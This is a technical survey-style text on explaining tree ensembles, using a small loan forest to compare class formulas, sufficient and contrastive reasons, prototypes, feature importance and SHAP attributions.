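In the loan forest, a refusal takes two votes, because the only possible tie goes to "refer". The inputs are the conditions under which each tree votes to refuse:

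- a: income is under 50 and debt is at least 40 (Tree 1)
- b: income is under 30 (Tree 2)
- c: debt is at least 40 (Tree 3)

Three comparators are enough to sort three inputs. The first takes a and b and produces "a or b" and "a and b". The second compares "a and b" with c, and its larger output is "(a and b) or c". The third compares this with "a or b". Its smaller output comes second in the final order, so it is the formula for at least two votes:

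(a or b) and ((a and b) or c).

The second bracket simplifies to "debt is at least 40", since "a and b" already requires that. When debt is at least 40, the first bracket simplifies to "income is under 50". The result is the same refusal formula as before. For larger forests, Ji and Darwiche use a standard design called an odd-even network. Its number of inputs must be a power of two, so they fill the spare inputs with "false".

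With more than two classes, the number of votes for one class may not settle whether it wins. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 60 gets one vote for referral, and the forest refers the application because the other two votes are split. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and five years of employment also gets one vote for referral, but the other two trees approve. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare the class with each of its rivals separately. If vᵢ of the n trees vote for class i and vⱼ for class j, then

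vᵢ ≥ vⱼ exactly when vᵢ + (n − vⱼ) ≥ n,

and n − vⱼ is the number of trees that do not vote for j. So they feed the network 2n formulas, two per tree: one for "votes for i" and one for "does not vote for j". Output number n is true exactly when i gets at least as many votes as j. Joining these outputs for all the rivals with "and" gives the formula for class i. In the comparison of referral with approval, the first applicant scores 1 + 2 = 3, which is enough, and the second scores 1 + 1 = 2, which is not.

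"At least as many" means that a tied input belongs to every class that shares the lead. In the loan forest, two groups tie with one vote per class: applicants with an income of at least 50 and a debt of at least 40, and those with an income under 30, a debt under 40 and at least two years of employment. Both groups would count as approved, referred and refused, and the refusal formula would become "debt is at least 40, or income is under 30 and employment is at least 2 years". The formula would then include employment, with the odd effect that longer employment brings a low earner into the class "refuse". This happens because Tree 3 votes for approval instead of referral, which turns a majority for referral into a tie.

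The auditor's conclusion about employment thus depends on the tie rule. The circuit can include such a rule if it uses output number n + 1 wherever a class must beat its rival outright. Ji and Darwiche found that less than 1% of their test cases belonged to several classes, and for later calculations they assigned those cases to the highest-ranked of the tied classes.

The size of a class formula grows at most in proportion to

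S + nk log² n,

where S is the total size of the single-tree formulas, n is the number of trees and k is the number of classes. There is one network for each rival class, its depth grows with log² n, and each layer has at most n comparators. Going from 100 trees to 1,000 multiplies the second term by 22.5. Joining trees leaf by leaf without pruning, by contrast, leads to exponential growth.

These circuits are quick to build, but people cannot easily read them. The three circuits for an Iris forest of 100 trees have 25,125 nodes in total, whereas Gossen and Steffen's method produced a decision diagram of 1,802 nodes for a forest of the same dimensions. Ji and Darwiche intend the circuits for computers. They also offer a slower version that produces decision diagrams, from which a program can efficiently derive the reasons for single predictions.

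Methods that pass the forest to a logic solver usually count votes differently. They add an extra variable for each tree, which is true when the tree votes for the class, and require enough of these variables to be true. Ji and Darwiche point out that the result is not a class formula, because it can be false even for a member of the class if the extra variables have the wrong values.

### Conditions that guarantee a class

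In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) call a set of feature values a global abductive explanation for class c if the model assigns c to every input with those values. A broker who wants to get a client's loan approved needs only one such explanation for "approve", not the full formula for that class. A set of feature values is a global contrastive explanation if the model never assigns c to an input with those values. Either kind of explanation is minimal if removing any of its values would break the guarantee.

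Their definitions use yes-or-no features, so in the loan forest each threshold test counts as a feature. The minimal conditions below exclude contradictory combinations.

| Class | Each of these guarantees it | Each of these rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | debt at least 40 and income under 50 | debt under 40; income at least 50 |
| Approve | debt under 40 and income at least 50; debt under 40, income at least 30 and employment at least 2 | debt at least 40; income under 30; income under 50 and employment under 2 |
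| Refer | debt at least 40 and income at least 50; debt under 40 and income under 30; debt under 40, income under 50 and employment under 2 | debt at least 40 and income under 50; debt under 40 and income at least 50; debt under 40, income at least 30 and employment at least 2; income from 30 up to 50 and employment at least 2 |

A single guarantee may cover only part of its class, and guarantees can overlap. For example, Ben meets both of the conditions that each guarantee approval. Joining all the guarantees for a class with "or" gives its class formula. "Refuse" has only one guarantee, so that guarantee is also its class formula.

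Some of these conditions are hard to spot in the formulas. For example, debt does not appear in the last entry in the table. Applicants with an income from 30 up to 50 and two years of employment never get a referral, because the forest approves them if their debt is under 40 and refuses them otherwise.

Ordyniak and colleagues work with two classes. They note that, for a single tree or rule list, any other case can be reduced to this one by renaming the class of interest 1 and all other classes 0. They leave open whether this also works for their ensemble algorithms. Renaming the classes in each tree before the vote can change the forest's prediction. In the loan forest, the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 60 would get one vote for "refer" and two for "not refer", although the original forest refers the application.

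### When there are only two classes

If a model has only two classes and no ties, the formula for one class is the negation of the formula for the other. Projection only renames the two leaves, so an exact class-level explanation is the same as an exact global one. One can still choose which class to write out. If the lender treated every outcome except approval as "not approved", two conditions would cover the approvals and three would cover the rest.

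Even this can fail when the trees' votes are tied. If half the trees vote for each class, Ji and Darwiche's construction puts the case in both classes, whereas the definition in *Random Forest Explanations*, part of the documentation for the Python library PyXAI, puts it in class 0. PyXAI computes explanations only for random forests with two classes, and its developers are still working on support for more.

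### Approximate rules for one class

The choice of class matters more when the description is approximate, because its errors can be mostly in one class. If a model flags 2% of transactions as fraud, an explanation that flags none has 98% fidelity but explains nothing about fraud. *TE2Rules* (Lal, Chen and Mithal, 2022) therefore also measures fidelity on only the cases the model predicts as positive, since the positive class is often rarer and more important. It found that Deng's rule lists and Hara and Hayashi's merged regions agreed very well with boosted trees overall but poorly on positive predictions, because most of their rules described the majority class.

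Their own method, TE2Rules, looks for rules for the positive class only:

1. Run a sample of training cases through the ensemble and list all the nodes that each case visits, across all the trees.
2. Among the cases that the ensemble predicts to be positive, find nodes that occur together, first singly, then in pairs, then in threes.
3. Turn each set of nodes into a rule by joining all the tests on the way to those nodes.
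4. Keep a rule if the ensemble predicts "positive" for at least 95% of the cases that meet it.
5. Repeatedly pick the rule that covers the most positive cases not yet covered, until none are left.

The second step uses the Apriori algorithm, which retailers can use to find products that customers often buy together. The algorithm saves work because a set of nodes can be common only if all its subsets are also common.

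Combining nodes from different trees lets the method find rules that no single tree contains. For example, when approval is the positive class, a node in Tree 1 and a node in Tree 3 together give the rule "income is at least 50 and debt is under 40", although no tree in the loan forest has a path that requires both. The other condition for approval comes from the "approve" leaves of Trees 2 and 3. The Tree 2 leaf alone would give the rule "income is at least 30 and debt is under 40", which wrongly includes some applicants whom the forest refers.

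Unlike Deng's method, TE2Rules checks its rules against the ensemble's predictions and never uses the true classes, so the rules can reproduce the model's mistakes. Lal and colleagues applied it to 50 boosted trees trained on COMPAS data, which contain a commercial algorithm's assessments of how likely offenders are to reoffend. The fourth step produced 316 rules, and the fifth picked ten of them. One rule predicts a high risk for people aged 36 or under with at least three prior offences. On new cases, the ten rules agreed with the model on 99.4% of those it rated high-risk and 91.5% of the others. These figures imply that about a tenth of the rules' high-risk predictions differ from the model's. Each rule allows a few such errors, which add up over the list.

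Another of the ten rules applies only to African Americans. This shows that some tree in the model tests race, since every condition comes from a tree. It does not prove that race changes anyone's rating, because a rule taken from a node includes every test above that node, whether or not the rule needs it. If none of the ten rules had mentioned race, race could still have affected ratings, because only an exact formula lets us infer from a feature's absence that it has no effect.

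### Typical members of a class

Another way to explain a class is to show a few representative members, called prototypes, instead of stating conditions. Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, choose them using the forest's measure of similarity, called proximity. The proximity of two cases is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. For example, Ana (income 25, debt 60, employment 5 years) and an applicant with an income of 40, the same debt and one year of employment reach the same leaf in Trees 1 and 3 but not in Tree 2, so their proximity is 2/3. The difference in employment does not affect their proximity, because no tree tests employment for applicants with this much debt.

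The prototype of a class with m members in the data is the member whose m nearest neighbours mostly belong to the class and whose more distant neighbours mostly do not. This extends an earlier definition by Leo Breiman, which considered only the nearest neighbours. If some members are too far from the prototype, the method splits the class into two groups and finds a prototype for each. It repeats this until every member is close to a prototype. A class such as "refer", with its two unlike groups, would probably need several prototypes.

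Tan and colleagues tested the prototypes by giving each new case the class of its nearest prototype. On the Iris data, three prototypes classified 87% of the test flowers correctly and six classified 93%, a difference of two flowers in a test set of 30. On a dataset of six glass types, 18 prototypes reached only 47%. A rival method using the same forest similarity reached 70%, but it needed 119 prototypes, too many to summarize a training set of 128 samples. These scores measure accuracy, not how well the prototypes represent the forest's own decisions.

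Prototypes also reveal little about where a class ends. Ana may be a typical refused applicant, but her case would not help a man with an income of 45, a debt of 41 and three years of employment. The forest predicts refusal for him too, but would predict approval if his debt were 39.

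## Explaining a single prediction: the path followed and what can be cut from it

Murtovi and colleagues treat the path a case follows through a single tree as a precise explanation of its prediction. The path guarantees the prediction, but some of the test results along it may have made no difference, and a reader who sees only the path cannot tell which.

### From many paths to one

A forest gives one path per tree. The simplest way to combine them is to join the conditions on the paths of the trees that voted for the winning class. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues call the result the direct reason in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021). For Ana (income 25, debt 60, five years of employment), all three loan trees predict refusal, and their joined paths simplify to "income under 30 and debt at least 40". That is short, but with a hundred trees the joined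 paths may involve almost every feature.

The aggregated diagram gives Ana a single path with three answers: employment at least 2, income under 30, and debt at least 40. This path is a worse explanation than the joined paths because it includes employment, which the diagram tests first for everybody. Ana might conclude that her five years in the job counted against her. The diagram for the class "refuse" has no employment test, so her path there is again "income under 30 and debt at least 40". In the smallest exact tree, which tests debt first, her path is "debt at least 40 and income under 50". All three structures compute the same function, so her paths differ because of how each structure arranges its tests, not because of the lending policy.

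Murtovi and colleagues follow one flower through their 20-tree Iris forest in the same way. Its petals are 2.4 long and 1.8 wide, its sepals 5.9 long and 2.5 wide, and the forest labels it setosa. In the 310-node diagram of the whole model, the flower's path has nine predicates:

- petal width at least 0.75, at least 1.7 and at least 1.75
- petal length under 4.95, under 4.85, under 2.6 and under 2.45
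- sepal width under 2.65
- sepal length under 5.95

In the 10-node diagram for setosa, the path has five predicates: petal width at least 0.75, and the same four upper bounds on petal length. A petal shorter than 2.45 is also shorter than 2.6, 4.85 and 4.95, so three of these bounds are redundant. Murtovi and colleagues delete them, which leaves "petal width at least 0.75 and petal length under 2.45". The class diagram had already removed both sepal measurements; the same deletion applied to the original nine predicates would have kept them and left four predicates in total.

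They call the final pair of conditions minimal, but they only delete a predicate when it follows from another one on the path. They don't check whether the flower could change class without the predicate. The width condition looks suspicious because setosas have narrow petals, so a width of at least 0.75 should count against the label. It is on the path because the diagram tests it and this unusual flower has wide petals. A flower with petals shorter than 2.45 and narrower than 0.75 would be a typical setosa, so the length condition may well be enough by itself. Checking this would require dropping the width condition and searching the diagram for a short-petalled flower of another species.

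Neither of Ana's two conditions implies the other, and both are needed to guarantee a refusal, but the income limit is stricter than necessary. If she raised her income to 35 to get past the "income under 30" condition, the forest would still predict a refusal.

### Dropping one feature at a time

A sufficient reason has to pass the stronger test. Let the case x have the feature values v₁ to vₙ and the class c. A set S of features is sufficient if

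f(y) = c for every input y with yᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S.

It is a sufficient reason if no feature can leave S without breaking this guarantee. The standard way to find one is to try each feature in turn:

1. Start with all the case's feature values fixed.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Search for a counterexample, meaning an input that matches all the values still fixed but gets another class.
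4. If there is none, leave the feature free for good. Otherwise fix it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had its turn.

One pass is enough. Freeing more features only adds inputs, so a counterexample found early on remains a counterexample later.

Employment can be cut from Ana's explanation because the forest predicts refusal for every applicant with her income and debt. Income must stay, because an applicant with her debt but an income of 60 gets a referral. Debt must stay too, because an applicant with her income but a debt of 20 gets a referral. Her only sufficient reason therefore consists of her income and her debt.

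Most of the computation is in step 3. With an exact diagram, a program can do this check like that of any other guarantee, using the values still fixed as the condition. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) check single trees by following every branch that the fixed values allow, and find this very fast.

For an ensemble without a diagram, a program can use a solver to search for a counterexample. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes this for boosted trees. The program turns every path into an implication, such as "if age is under 25, tree 1 outputs −2", adds the feature values still fixed, and has the solver look for an input whose total falls on the other side of zero. If the solver proves that none exists, the feature being tested can be cut. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models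 with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) describes a search for counterexamples in random forests with the kind of solver that Takemura and Inoue used to select rules. This search can be very hard for large forests.

The search can also find inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man, and a feature may stay in the reason only because of them. For single trees, Izza and colleagues show how to add rules that exclude such inputs.

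A case can have several sufficient reasons, and which one the program finds depends on the order in which it frees the features. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a three-tree forest that recognises Cattleya orchids by four yes-or-no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (each new shoot grows from the side of the last). A plant with all four has two sufficient reasons. One is fragrance and sympodial growth, and the other is leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. If the program frees fragrance first, it ends with the three-feature reason, from which it can remove nothing more. If it frees the leaves first, it finds the two-feature reason. A minimal reason is therefore not always the shortest one, and finding the shortest is a harder problem.

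Some sufficient reasons are not on the path, so trimming the path cannot reveal them. Izza and colleagues give the example of a small tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. It predicts "skip" for every long message without testing anything else, so the path for a long follow-up by an unknown author contains only "long". But the tree also predicts "skip" for every short follow-up by an unknown author, so "follow-up" and "unknown author" together are a second sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues set such reasons aside because they want to explain the path, but for someone asking about that particular message, the second reason is as valid as the first.

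### Settling for a majority of the trees

Audemard and colleagues propose an easier check for forests with two classes. A majoritary reason is a set of the case's feature values that guarantees the votes of more than half the trees, each taken separately, and that loses this property if any value is removed. The program frees features one at a time as before, but it only has to check each tree separately and count those whose vote is certain, which is quick even for large forests.

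A majoritary reason may contain unnecessary features. In the orchid forest, fragrance and sympodial growth guarantee only Tree 2's vote. Tree 1 can still vote against, but whenever it does, Tree 3 votes in favour. The plant therefore always gets two votes, although no particular pair of trees is certain to supply them. The check for majoritary reasons cannot detect this, so every majoritary reason for the plant has three features. The paper's introduction states that every sufficient reason is also majoritary, which this example disproves. Audemard and colleagues prove that, in a forest of three or more trees, even the shortest majoritary reason can have arbitrarily many more features than any sufficient reason.

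In the experiments, however, majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter than sufficient ones. This may be partly because the program tried 50 random orders for each majoritary reason and kept the shortest result, but computed only one sufficient reason per case. A majoritary reason still guarantees the prediction, because it fixes the votes of a majority of the trees. It is a reasonable choice when the exact search takes too long, though it doesn't show that every listed feature mattered.

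### Exact values or ranges

Taken literally, Ana's sufficient reason is "income 25 and debt 60". It guarantees a refusal only for people with exactly those figures, so it reveals little about the policy. A reason that gave ranges would be more useful, and one way to get them is to keep the conditions on the path instead of Ana's exact values.

Izza and colleagues recommend this for trees. In one of their examples, a tree predicts whether a 25-year-old with two prior offences will reoffend. The path conditions widen "age 25" to "age at most 25". They point out that the condition on prior offences could be wider than the one on the path, "two or more", but leave this to future work.

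Ben's case shows that the choice between values and ranges can change which features count as necessary. He has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and five years of employment, and his path in the loan diagram is "employment at least 2, income at least 30, debt under 40". With these ranges, the employment condition has to stay, because an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and one year in the job meets the other two conditions, but the forest refers that applicant. If income and debt are instead fixed at Ben's values, the employment condition can be dropped, because the forest approves everyone with an income of 60 and a debt of 20.

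Both results are correct, because the first covers everyone on Ben's path and the second covers only people with his income. Izza and colleagues state as a general result that a minimal reason for a path is also a minimal reason for every case that follows it. That holds if all features are yes-or-no, since the path then fixes the value of each feature it tests. It can fail when features are numbers with several thresholds, as Ben's case shows. A minimal reason for his path has three features, but two are enough for his own case.

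Ji and Darwiche derive a formula called the complete reason, which combines all the sufficient reasons for a decision and does not depend on any one path. They treat numbers as intervals, so Ana's income counts as "under 30" and Ben's as "at least 50".

In their example, a small tree classifies Susan, a patient aged 55 or over, overweight and with blood type A, as susceptible to a disease. Her complete reason is "aged 55 or over, and either blood type A or overweight". It contains two sufficient reasons, her age with her blood type and her age with her weight. A complete reason may use only values that the case has, whereas a general reason may use any condition that is true of the case, including a choice between values, so it can cover more people. Susan's general reason shows that her age would also have been enough with blood type B.

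For Ana, the complete reason is "income under 30 and debt at least 40", and the general reason is "income under 50 and debt at least 40". The general reason is the broadest correct statement about her refusal, and in this case it is also the formula for the whole class. Ben's general reason is likewise the formula for approval. Ji and Darwiche extract general sufficient reasons from a general reason. These use ranges but no more features than they need.

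| Explanation | Ana (refused) | Ben (approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined paths of the trees that agreed | income under 30, debt at least 40 | income at least 50, debt under 40, employment at least 2 |
| Path in the whole-model diagram | employment at least 2, income under 30, debt at least 40 | employment at least 2, income at least 30, debt under 40 |
| Path in the class diagram | income under 30, debt at least 40 | employment at least 2, income at least 30, debt under 40 |
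| Sufficient reason | income 25, debt 60 | income 60, debt 20 |
| General sufficient reason | income under 50, debt at least 40 | income at least 50, debt under 40 |

Every entry in the table guarantees the outcome, but the entries differ in how many other applicants they cover and in how much they include that isn't needed to guarantee Ana's or Ben's outcome.

### How much longer a path can be

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs, such as a missed payment. Izza and colleagues prove that every decision tree for this rule has a path with ten tests that ends in a refusal, although any one sign is a sufficient reason for refusal.

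The proof follows the tree from the root. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" leads to refusal. After a "no", the same problem remains with nine signs, so the tree has to test another, and so on. The last refusal comes after nine "no" answers and one "yes". The applicant on this path has only the last sign, which would have been enough for refusal whatever the other nine answers were. This holds for any order of tests, so no training algorithm can avoid the long path. With m signs, the path is m times as long as the reason, so the ratio has no upper limit. The same reasoning applies to decision diagrams, because they also test one predicate at a time.

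*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) made the same point earlier with a different rule, under which an outcome requires both features in at least one pair. In a tree for this rule, a path can contain every feature while the reason for the prediction contains only two. The paper also gives a simpler example, a tree with two tests that predicts whether someone will play tennis. For a humid, overcast day the path is "high humidity, overcast", but the tree predicts play on every overcast day, whatever the humidity. Even trees that an algorithm has made as small as possible can have paths with unnecessary tests. In one such tree, for tic-tac-toe positions, a path tests five squares when two of them guarantee the prediction.

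Some long paths cannot be shortened. An applicant with none of the ten warning signs is accepted only because all ten answers are "no", so an explanation that omitted any of them would be wrong. The length of a sufficient reason depends on the model's rule and on the case, and some cases have no short one.

Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. A tree is still easy to explain, because their algorithm extracts a sufficient reason from it very quickly. But the theorem shows that we can't assume every test on a path is part of the reason.

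### Is the shorter reason better?

Izza and colleagues prefer short reasons because people can take in only a limited amount of information and superfluous conditions can mislead them. A physician who reads a list of ten symptoms, only two of which determined the diagnosis, may concentrate on the wrong ones. If one reason is part of another, the shorter one is also the stronger statement about the model, because it covers every case that the longer one covers and usually more.

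This argument does not help when neither reason contains the other. Ben, for example, meets both conditions that guarantee approval. "Income at least 50 and debt under 40" has fewer features, and it shows him that he could change jobs without losing the approval. "Income at least 30, debt under 40 and employment at least 2" is longer, but it shows him that his income could fall by half as long as he stays in work. Which is better depends on whether he is considering changing jobs or cutting his hours. Ji and Darwiche's general sufficient reasons include only the first, although the general reason contains both.

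A short reason can also hide how close a decision was. All three trees refuse Ana, as they do everyone with an income under 30 and a debt of at least 40. The broader reason, "income under 50 and debt at least 40", still guarantees a refusal, but not a unanimous one. It also covers an applicant with an income of 40, whom the forest refuses by only two votes to one because Tree 2 votes to refer.

Chagas and colleagues turned this observation into a method for boosted trees with two classes, where a total further from zero means higher confidence. In their example with two trees, a petal width of 1.9 guarantees the label setosa, but the total is either −5 or −3 depending on petal length. The guaranteed confidence is therefore the one for −3, about 95%. They define the minimum confidence threshold of a reason as the total closest to zero among all the inputs that the reason covers.

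A modified check lets the algorithm find a reason with a stronger guarantee. After freeing a feature, the program computes the weakest total that the remaining fixed values allow, rather than only checking whether another class is possible. It leaves the feature free only if that total still meets a limit chosen by the user. With a limit of zero, the result is an ordinary sufficient reason. The limit cannot be stricter than the case's own total, because the reason always covers the case itself.

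They tested this on four datasets, with 100 cases from each class. Ordinary reasons often guaranteed little more than a bare majority. For one class in a spam dataset, the model's average confidence was 92%, but the ordinary reasons, which used about 13 of the 57 features, guaranteed only 52%. When the limit was three quarters of each case's total, the guarantee rose to 89% and the reasons grew to about 19 features.

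A better reason sometimes drops features that the first one used. For one person in a census dataset, the model was 98% confident. The ordinary reason had five features and guaranteed 51% confidence, while another with six features guaranteed 89%. The second reason left out the person's occupation and age and added marital status, working hours and capital losses. Chagas and colleagues could improve the guarantee without using more features in between 1% and 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class. The program normally stops at whichever minimal reason its order of features leads to, so it can easily miss a more informative one of the same length.

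The confidence here is the model's own score, which need not match how often the model is right. Even when a reason guarantees 89% confidence, the model may correctly label fewer than 89% of the people it covers. The guarantee still helps readers see whether the explanation groups a clear case with borderline ones, which is often worth including a few more features.

### What would have to change

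A sufficient reason explains why Ana got a refusal, but she may be more interested in what would have prevented it. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the class. In the notation used above, a set Y of features qualifies if

f(y) ≠ c for some input y with yᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y,

and no smaller part of Y is enough. Ana has two contrastive explanations, her income and her debt. She can escape refusal by raising her income to at least 50 or by lowering her debt below 40. Employment appears in neither, because no change to it alone makes a difference and she never needs to combine it with another change.

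Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the class could change while the features that guarantee it stayed the same. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap with every sufficient reason, and vice versa, so each kind of explanation determines the other. Both of the orchid's sufficient reasons include sympodial growth, so sympodial growth is a contrastive explanation by itself. Fragrance appears in only one of them, so disqualifying the plant by changing its fragrance also requires changing its leaves or the size of its flowers to break the other reason.

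A sufficient reason guarantees the predicted class while it holds, but it does not show which changes would alter that class. Takemura and colleagues mistakenly write that changing anything in the reason changes the class. For example, an orchid that loses its fragrance no longer meets the reason "fragrant and sympodial", yet the forest still assigns it to the same class because of its leaves, large flowers and growth.

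A contrastive explanation of this kind also identifies the features to change but not how far to change them. Ji and Darwiche distinguish necessary reasons from general necessary reasons. At least one way of breaking a necessary reason changes the class, but not every way does. Ana's "income under 30" is an example, because an income of 60 gets her a referral but an income of 40 does not. Any change that breaks a general necessary reason, such as "income under 50", changes the class, so only general necessary reasons are safe for practical advice. Similarly, replacing the two values in Susan's necessary reason does not always change her prediction. Changing her to blood type O and normal weight does, but changing her to blood type AB and underweight does not.

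Ji and Darwiche define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of features that must change to alter the class. Ana's refusal has a robustness of one, because she would have to change only her income or her debt, either doubling the first or cutting the second by more than a third. Robustness does not measure how hard a change is or whether it is feasible. Lowering Susan's age also counts as one change, although she cannot do it.

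A change that moves an applicant out of one class may not move her into the class she wants. If Ana raises her income to 50 or brings her debt under 40, the forest refers her application to a human instead of approving it. To find out what would get her approved, Ji and Darwiche would merge the other outcomes, "refuse" and "refer", into a single class and look for changes that take her out of it. With her five years of employment, she needs both a debt under 40 and an income of at least 30. No single change is enough, however large. With a debt of 60, for example, an income of 500 still leads to a referral.

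## Attributions: scores for features in place of conditions

An attribution gives each feature a number measuring how much it contributed to an output. For Ana's refusal, the attribution might be "income 0.5, debt 0.5, employment 0". Attributions are the most common kind of explanation for tree ensembles, and can cover a whole model, a class or a single case. They contain no thresholds, so Ana could not learn from hers that an income of 50 would end the refusal.

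### Importance scores for the whole model

Impurity-based importance is a by-product of training. The training algorithm chooses each test to produce groups of cases that are less mixed in class than the group it splits. A common measure of this mixture is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p², where p is each class's share of the group. It is 0 if all cases have the same class and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two classes. A feature's importance is the total fall in impurity from all tests on it, weighted by the share of training cases that reach each test and averaged over the trees.

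This number depends on where the tests are in the tree. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with both a job and a guarantor, and all four combinations are equally common. The impurity at the root is 0.375. If the tree tests for a job first, the impurity falls to 0.25, and the test for a guarantor removes the rest. The job's importance is then 0.125 and the guarantor's is 0.25, although both play the same role in the lender's rule.

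Now suppose that one in ten applicants with only a guarantor also gets approved. The algorithm will test for the guarantor first, since this now reduces impurity more, and the guarantor's importance drops to about 0.15 even though approval depends on it more than before. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that simple gain-based importance lacks consistency, the property that rules this out.

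Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced with random forests in 2001, uses predictions instead. It shuffles a feature's values among the cases, runs the model again and records how far accuracy falls. Suppose the data contain only Ana and Ben, and the forest classifies both correctly. Swapping either their incomes or their debts makes the forest refer both of them, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0. Swapping employment changes nothing because both have five years, so employment scores 0, although the forest uses it to separate approvals from referrals among other applicants.

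Shuffling can also create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's predictions for them count towards the score. Because the score measures accuracy, a feature that changes many predictions without improving them can score close to 0.

### Sharing out one prediction

Shapley values can explain a single case. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The best-known tool for this is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented in 2017. With n features in a set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

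φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i becomes known, over all orders.

The result depends on how v(S) handles the unknown features. The simplest choice is to take their values from one other case, the baseline. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) calls this baseline SHAP.

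The output here is the share of trees that vote to refuse, which is 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. We start from Ben's application as the baseline and substitute Ana's values. Her income alone changes Tree 2's vote to refuse, and her debt alone changes Tree 3's. Together they change all three votes. Income therefore adds 1/3 to the output if it is substituted before debt and 2/3 if it is substituted after, an average of 1/2. Debt also gets 1/2, and employment gets 0 because Ana and Ben have the same value for it.

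Another applicant, Carl, has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and five years of employment. No tree votes to refuse him either. Giving him Ana's income again adds one vote to refuse, but giving him her debt now adds two, because his own income is already low enough for Tree 1 to refuse him once his debt is high. Income adds 1/3 and debt adds 2/3 whichever is changed first, so these are their scores.

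Ana's sufficient reason is her income and debt in both cases, because those two values guarantee the refusal whoever she is compared with. The scores measure how much of the difference in votes between Ana and another applicant comes from each feature. Debt explains more of the difference from Carl because the gap between Ana's income and his has less effect on the votes. Molnar illustrates this dependence on the comparison group in a 2025 *Mindful Modeler* post about why height doesn't matter in the NBA.

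Ana's scores add up to 1, the whole difference in output between her and the baseline. Shapley values always have this property, called efficiency. They also give equal scores to features that always contribute equally, give 0 to features that never change v, and add together when two models are added. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Shapley values as the only attribution method with all these properties. Lundberg and Lee made a similar claim, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that it is false as they stated it, though it can be repaired. Uniqueness only means that each choice of v has one set of Shapley values, so one still has to decide which v to use.

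### How TreeSHAP uses the trees

The formula requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for each feature, too many to try for a model with dozens of features. Lundberg and colleagues avoid this with TreeSHAP, the algorithm behind *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). Because Shapley values add up, the scores for a forest's vote share are the averages of the scores for its trees, and one can treat each leaf of a tree separately. (This shortcut fails for the class that wins the vote, for which Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove that exact Shapley values are intractable in general.)

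The interventional version of TreeSHAP compares the case being explained with a baseline case. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that this saves computation because, for each leaf, the algorithm only has to check which of the two cases passes each test on the path to that leaf.

- If both pass, the test makes no difference.
- If neither passes, no mixture of the two cases can reach the leaf, so it contributes nothing.
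- If only one passes, a mixture must take that feature from that case.

A leaf also contributes nothing if it needs the same feature from both the case and the baseline. Otherwise, if the leaf has value w and needs a features from the case and b from the baseline, each of the a features gets w · (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each of the b features gets −w · a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

For the share of refuse votes, a "refuse" leaf has the value 1 and every other leaf 0. When Ana is compared with Carl, reaching the "refuse" leaf requires only her debt in Trees 1 and 3, and only her income in Tree 2. Averaging over the trees gives 2/3 for debt and 1/3 for income, as before, without trying any mixtures.

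Scores can also be negative. Dina has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and one year of employment, and two trees vote to approve her. Explaining Ana's share of approval votes against Dina's gives scores of −1/2 for income, −1/3 for debt and +1/6 for employment. The employment score comes from Tree 3, which approves applicants with a low debt and at least two years of employment. Ana's five years count in her favour, although no length of employment could change her refusal.

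In practice, the interventional version averages such comparisons over a background dataset. The path-dependent version needs no background data. It follows both branches when a test concerns an unknown feature, and weights each branch by the share of training cases that took it. For example, if half the training cases for Tree 1 had an income of at least 50, that tree's refusal score is 1/2 when only Ana's debt is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives TreeSHAP's running time as O(TLD²) for T trees with L leaves and depth D.

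*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that the interventional version depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, while the path-dependent version also depends on the trees' internal structure. Two trees that compute the same function can therefore get different path-dependent scores. For the rule that requires a job and a guarantor, suppose that of 100 training cases, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only a job and 10 have only a guarantor. For an applicant with both, a tree that tests for the job first gives the job 0.45 and the guarantor 0.15. A tree that tests for the guarantor first reverses these scores. With the same 100 cases as background, the interventional version gives each feature 0.3 for either tree. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two equivalent trees in which one feature's path-dependent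 scores have opposite signs.

The interventional version often tests combinations of values that could never occur, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns, so its scores can depend on the model's outputs for impossible applicants. *VARSHAP* (2025) cites a proof that SHAP can give arbitrarily different scores for two models that behave identically near the case being explained, because the models may differ elsewhere.

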